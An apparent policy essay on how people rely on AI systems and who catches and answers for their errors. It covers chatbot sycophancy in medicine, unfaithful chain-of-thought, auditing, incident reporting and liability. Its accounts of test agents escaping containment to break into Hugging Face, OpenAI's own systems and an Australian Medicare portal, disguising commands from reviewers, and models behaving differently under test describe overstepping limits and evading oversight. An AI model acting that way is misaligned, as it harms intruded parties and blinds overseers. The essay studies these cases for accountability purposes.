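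Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a chain of thought encourages deference because it reads like a person working through a problem. Users come to see the system as something that can think, and since they have also heard that AI is more intelligent than people, they conclude that they should defer to its thinking. But the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and many users see only a summary written by a smaller model. Lack and colleagues therefore want to discourage people from asking AI models for reasons. Their explanation is an argument, not an experimental result. Chen and colleagues' findings fit it, but participants in that study might have deferred simply because the reasoning sounded sensible.

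Some errors in reasoning are also easier to notice than others. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people reported an error in 69% of cases with a planted contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% when the researchers had removed an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of cases that had none. A patient who reads a chatbot's reasoning about two medicines could easily miss that it never mentions her kidney disease. Goldman thought novices could learn something from how well experts argue, but the quality of a chatbot's arguments is a less useful guide if it can argue fluently for a wrong answer.

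In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, which most people would not have had time to check during the conversation.

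Chatbots can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated patients consulted medical chatbots based on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a model for medical use. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding during pregnancy, but tended to treat them as less urgent when patients played down their symptoms, for example by writing "literally just a tiny amount". A doctor should also take new information into account, but a patient's reluctance to make a wasted trip isn't evidence that she is well. Since simulated patients can behave differently from real ones, these tests don't show how often this happens in practice.

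*SIM-UT* cites experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which people rated flattering replies as better and more trustworthy. A company that judged its medical chatbot by user satisfaction might therefore make it more dangerous. A patient who should have gone to hospital would be pleased to hear that she could stay at home, and the company might never learn of the mistake.

Lawyers have been misled too, even though they know how to check a citation. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in Mata v. Avianca that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. A legal database would have exposed the mistake within minutes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts in many countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings.

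### Can people lose the skill to check?

Some evidence supports Lange's worry that physicians could lose skills by always deferring. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

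The doctors were experienced, so the researchers suspected that using AI had made them less attentive. Critics replied that the clinics were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The researchers had not randomly assigned patients to the two periods, so later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, but it may be long enough to form a habit of waiting for the computer to flag something.

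A randomised trial could settle this by giving only some doctors access to AI and then testing all of them without it. If the decline is real, it would harm patients whenever the system was unavailable. It could also make doctors worse at noticing the adenomas the system misses.

### Which remedies work?

Explanations are a popular remedy for misplaced reliance, but their results in experiments are mixed. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the explanations may not have caused the gain, because the experiments differed in other ways. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to rely on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves reduced reliance on wrong answers, but a developer can hardly ensure that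 only wrong answers come with contradictory explanations.

Providing sources worked better in the same experiment, because it reduced reliance on wrong answers. But sources can help only if people take them into account, and Lack and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. A list of sources can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. When physicians in Yan and colleagues' study preferred the agent's reasoning, the reason they gave most often was that it cited literature or guidelines. In 15 of the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, they did so because it had misapplied what it found, which a patient would probably not have noticed.

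Stating uncertainty can reduce overreliance on AI. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. If a system added such a phrase to every answer, people would learn to ignore it.

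A warning that an AI may be wrong is more useful when it appears mainly on wrong answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AI systems that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a system was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. For every ten-point increase in that chance, people's accuracy with the system rose by about two percentage points relative to the better of the person alone and the system alone.

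Another approach is to ask for the user's own answer first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion. With 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. Chen and colleagues' participants all answered first, and seeing the model's reasoning still made them agree with the model more. Answering first may have helped them, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step, so we can't tell how much.

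Physicians who find these methods tiresome may stop using them on a busy day, so it may be better to change how physicians and AI divide the work. *AutoAnalysis* found better results in experiments where people and AI did different parts of a task, and the combination in those experiments also compared better with the stronger of the two working alone. This is another association that experiments still need to test. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided the work in a similar way, but the radiologists still had to judge when to believe the system.

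## Who can find, correct and answer for an AI system's errors?

A radiologist who notices that an AI system has missed a tumour can help that patient, but she can't tell whether the system is missing similar tumours at other hospitals. When people make mistakes, other people and institutions handle the problems that one observer can't. Licensing boards set standards for entering a profession, reviewers inspect work that nobody has complained about, staff report accidents, people appeal against decisions that harm them, and courts make whoever was at fault pay. Some version of each arrangement exists for AI systems, but several are voluntary and others exist only in laws that haven't taken effect.

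### Two breaches and how they came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

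Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May some of the models OpenAI was testing had reached the internet, and one of its teams noticed. The company later admitted that it could have responded faster to early signs like this. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity, but it had switched some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It promised stricter isolation, closer monitoring of what agents write and do, and a single process for responding to incidents.

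The other breach took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it.

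OpenAI reported its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and said it had spent the weeks before the email "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

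Checking the facts first is reasonable, but anyone else who found the same weakness in the portal could have used it in the meantime. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. The Australian government had noticed nothing, and might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI hadn't looked for it and chosen to disclose it. Most errors by AI systems are more like the Australian case. For example, a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot often doesn't know that it was bad.

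### Who decides whether a system is good enough?

A physician needs a licence to treat patients. In the United States, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, which considers the evidence for that use. A general-purpose chatbot can answer questions about tumours without authorisation, as long as its developer doesn't market it as a medical device. The EU's AI Act and the new American state laws on advanced AI impose duties on developers of the models behind such chatbots, but don't require a licence before release.

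A licence for release would not have prevented either breach, because both happened during internal tests. Illinois has tried to address this with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, the largest developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). But the developers write these frameworks and choose the thresholds in them.

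Marchal and colleagues want people to agree on standards before developers deploy AI systems widely as sources of knowledge. Their framework, published in March 2026, asks three things of a system:

- **Competence.** Experts should test it in each field, including on whether it separates established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and whether it updates related answers when it learns something new.
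- **Falsifiability.** It should give its evidence and reasoning in a form that others can check and rebut, and state what would make its conclusion wrong.
- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** It should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes. It doesn't need the inner life of an honest person, only to behave reliably like one.

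They add that no system can be trustworthy without institutions around it, just as human experts depend on peer review and penalties for dishonesty. They suggest digital credentials that identify each AI agent and its owner, signed records of who produced a piece of information and how, and protected collections of knowledge that humans have checked. They also want public logs of significant changes to models and a way to retract answers that turn out to be false.

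All eight researchers work for Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google would have to meet any such standards, so they have a reason to prefer ones it can easily satisfy. They do argue that the public, not developers, should decide how much error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law, but they don't propose an error rate for either field. The threshold rule from earlier could supply one for a particular use, but a company, a hospital and a patient may disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is.

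The standard for virtuous behaviour is the hardest to test, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A system could therefore pass tests of competence and still do what OpenAI's agents did.

### Can people rebut an AI system's reasoning?

Peer reviewers can reject a paper for a bad argument, and appeal judges can overturn a ruling for bad reasoning. Marchal and colleagues want people to be able to challenge AI systems in the same way, but they acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may be an after-the-fact rationalisation.

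In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a professor thought the answer was A. When models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases the models gave different reasons, which would have misled anyone checking why they had chosen their answers. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

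People can still rebut an AI system's stated reasons even if those reasons didn't influence its answer. If a chatbot tells a woman that two medicines are safe together because the body breaks them down in different ways, a pharmacist can check that claim about how the body breaks them down. If the claim is false, the pharmacist has refuted the chatbot's argument.

But the pharmacist can't conclude that the chatbot will be right about the next pair of medicines, because it may not have used the reasoning it gave. For the same reason, a developer who corrects a mistake in the stated reasoning may leave the real cause of the error in place. People can use a model's stated reasons to check a claim, but they need other evidence to judge whether the model is reliable.

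To get some of this evidence, Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes recording, for every important choice an AI agent makes, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. Someone else can then create that condition and see whether the agent does choose differently. If a chatbot says it advised against two medicines because of a patient's kidney disease, a tester can remove the kidney disease from the question and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one, or not the only one. Lumbroso supports the idea with illustrations from his own work, not a controlled experiment, so we don't yet know how well it would catch misleading explanations.

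The Hugging Face investigation shows that written reasoning can still be very useful. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outside researchers read it to learn why agents had joined the attack. They also found that an agent had disguised a command it had run in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Signed records like those Marchal and colleagues propose would make this harder, if developers stored them where the agents couldn't change them. But a signature proves only where a record came from, so a signed record could still be false.

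### Who inspects the developers?

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order changes and, if necessary, withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent private auditor check each year that they are complying with their frameworks. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably only a handful today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). Illinois is the first American state to require such audits. California and New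 York have similar laws without them, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

An auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own framework may have to approve a company whose promises were weak, as long as it kept them. For example, if a framework promised to review suspicious behaviour by agents within 60 days, a developer that took 54 days to find a breach would pass. TechNet, a group of technology executives, raised the opposite concern, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

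TechNet has a point, because the science is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to learn much about other settings from test results (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). But auditors can check some things without solving this problem, including whether monitoring was switched on and how long the company took to respond to an alert.

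Buyers and regulators also need to know which auditors are competent. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register would help the public identify an auditor and learn of any complaints, but it would not by itself show that the auditor's tests were good.

Most inspection of the leading developers is voluntary. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord isn't legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to go further by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have.

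The terms of such arrangements vary widely. The table compares the Hugging Face investigation with two later agreements, described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
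| People | Three, for six days | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Over 1,000 transcripts from a period that OpenAI chose | Similar to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove almost anything not yet public | Anthropic has no veto, but can remove information in narrow categories set beforehand | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

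Investigators had only six days for the Hugging Face investigation. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day on site. The researchers had too much text to read, so they used AI models to analyse it, and METR's chief scientist found those models "very credulous" about the agents' accounts. The investigators also had no mandate to examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's plans to prevent another incident. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought that attack was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

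The two later agreements are improvements. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, so readers will at least know when something important is missing. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if the company confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other groups, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

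Both companies could still end these arrangements or refuse to renew them. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Who pays the inspectors?

A developer that investigates itself has a conflict of interest. It knows more about its system than anyone else, but a frank report could drive away customers or invite lawsuits. OpenAI admitted in its report that it had missed early signs, but Forlini points out that it left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Outsiders would want those instructions to judge how far the company's choices had encouraged the attack.

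An outside auditor can have a conflict of interest too. In Illinois, each developer will hire its own auditor, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose a client. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

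METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It also depends on companies to give it access. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but researchers with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to consider whether they would be invited back.

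Good evidence that payment matters comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't say how much was due to payment alone. A state could copy all of these changes by charging AI developers a levy, assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat some of their tests. It would need more qualified auditors than exist today, and would have to keep each developer's secrets safe from its competitors.

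Inspectors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. SB 315 will require large developers to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns and will forbid retaliation, but these protections don't start until 2028 either.

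### Who has to be told?

From 2028, developers covered by Illinois's SB 315 must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident puts anyone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. California already requires such reports, but allows 15 days in less urgent cases.

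If the 72-hour rule had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the breach might not have counted as a reportable incident. Hunton's examples are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer outside a controlled test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An agent that looks at statistics and file names on a government server may not fit either description. Even if it did, OpenAI would have to report it to officials in Illinois, who could tell Canberra but aren't the people who need to repair the server.

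A better rule would also require developers to notify anyone their system has harmed or intruded on. Many countries already require this of companies that lose customers' personal data. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, wants to require reports of incidents and containment failures, and co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act. METR wants developers to record all such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

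These proposals deal with agents that misbehave, but nobody has a comparable system for ordinary wrong answers. A physician who learns that a patient took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice can complain to the developer, but a physician in another city with a similar patient has no reliable way to find that complaint. If both could report to a shared register, someone might notice that the chatbot kept making the same mistake. Most reports would be hard to verify unless users saved the conversation, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days.

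### Can the person affected appeal?

A convicted defendant can ask a higher court to review the case, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. EU data protection law gives people similar recourse when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing a loan. They can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

This right is of little use if the human merely approves what the software decided. Lumbroso distinguishes overseers who understand a decision from those who only accept or reject it, which a person can do without understanding it at all. A loan officer who hears an appeal should therefore recheck the applicant's income and debts, and be able to overrule the software without giving more justification than agreeing with it would require.

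Successful appeals can also leave the faulty system running. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated calculation, which was simple arithmetic rather than AI, to claim that welfare recipients had been overpaid. The calculation spread each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, which gave the wrong result for people with irregular work. In 2017, members of an independent tribunal began to rule that such debts had no legal basis, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The government neither challenged the rulings in court nor stopped the scheme. It conceded in a test case in 2019 and agreed in 2020 to repay A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. An appeal body needs the power to demand a review of every similar decision.

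Someone who takes a chatbot's advice has even less protection, because the advice isn't an official decision. She can tell the developer that the answer was wrong, but the developer doesn't have to reply. The retractions that Marchal and colleagues suggest would help if they reached the people who had received the false answer. A company that stores conversations could search for those people and warn them, but it would have to read through private medical questions, and many users might prefer that it didn't store their conversations at all.

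### Who pays for the damage?

Companies usually can't escape responsibility by blaming their software. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for one after the trip. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

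That case was easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and Moffatt had saved its answer. The woman whose lung tumour an AI system missed would have a harder time. The hospital could say that it relied on the developer's tests, and the developer could say that the hospital shouldn't have let the system clear scans that no radiologist read. Like a patient who sues a physician for malpractice, she would have to show that someone was at fault and that an earlier diagnosis would have helped her, but the system's opacity would make her case harder.

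The EU has made part of this easier with new product liability rules, which treat software, including AI systems, as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. If a system is so complex that proving the defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect once the person shows that one is likely. In 2025, the EU abandoned a separate proposal for an AI liability law.

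SB 315 won't help people who want compensation, because it doesn't give private citizens a right to sue. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million. The maximum penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that makes $500 million, the smallest that has to have an audit. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers, so the publicity may worry them more than the fine.

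It's also unclear what crime, if any, anyone committed in the Medicare breach. Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a government taskforce is examining whether the breach broke that law and whether the law is suited to AI agents. OpenAI says its models did things the company didn't intend. If a crime requires intent to break in, a prosecutor might have nobody to charge, even though a person who deliberately did the same thing could go to prison. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

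### One fix for every copy, and one fault

Correcting a profession can take years. Six years passed between the 1988 ulcer trial and the official advice to treat ulcers with antibiotics, and each physician then had to learn of the advice and change what she prescribed. An AI developer can sometimes correct every copy of its system in a day, faster than any medical authority could change the habits of every physician in the world. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users too much, and began withdrawing it three days later.

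But the update had also reached users worldwide within days, and a shared fault can keep causing damage after it is corrected. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand, and airlines cancelled flights for days.

Whether central correction is an advantage depends on how soon someone finds the fault. Imagine that 1,000 hospitals use the same system to calculate doses for a total of 100,000 patients a day, and that a fault harms one patient in 10,000, or ten a day. Staff recognise and report one in 20 of these harms, or one every two days. If all reports go to the developer, and the developer starts investigating after the fifth, the fault will harm about 100 patients before the investigation starts, and another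 30 if the repair takes three days.

If each hospital keeps its reports to itself, it will have only one about every five and a half years and will probably dismiss it as bad luck. The system could be corrected everywhere at once, but nobody would know that it needed correcting. If the developer stayed silent about what it had found for 29 days before acting, as OpenAI did before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, the fault would harm another 290 patients.

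A slow repair harms more people when a system is more widely used. With ten times as many patients, the five reports would arrive in one day instead of ten, so the fault would still harm about 100 people before the investigation. But during a three-day repair, it would harm 300 people instead of 30. A developer whose system is in every hospital should therefore be able to switch off a faulty function immediately, and hospitals should be able to calculate doses without it until the repair is ready.

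Developers cannot correct every copy of an AI system. Anyone who has downloaded an openly available model can keep using the faulty version, and a hospital may have postponed updates to test them first. Such testing is sensible, since a hurried correction can introduce a new fault everywhere at once. Developers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few hospitals before the rest, though the others will then have the old fault for longer.

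Correcting a system also doesn't help the people it has already misjudged. If a hospital learns that its scan system overlooked tumours behind the heart, an update will protect future patients, but the people whose tumours the system missed will still believe they are healthy. The hospital can run stored scans through the corrected version and call back anyone it flags, which is much easier than asking a physician to re-examine everyone she saw last year. Somebody has to order that search and pay radiologists to check the results, and the hospital can't begin until the developer tells it about the fault.
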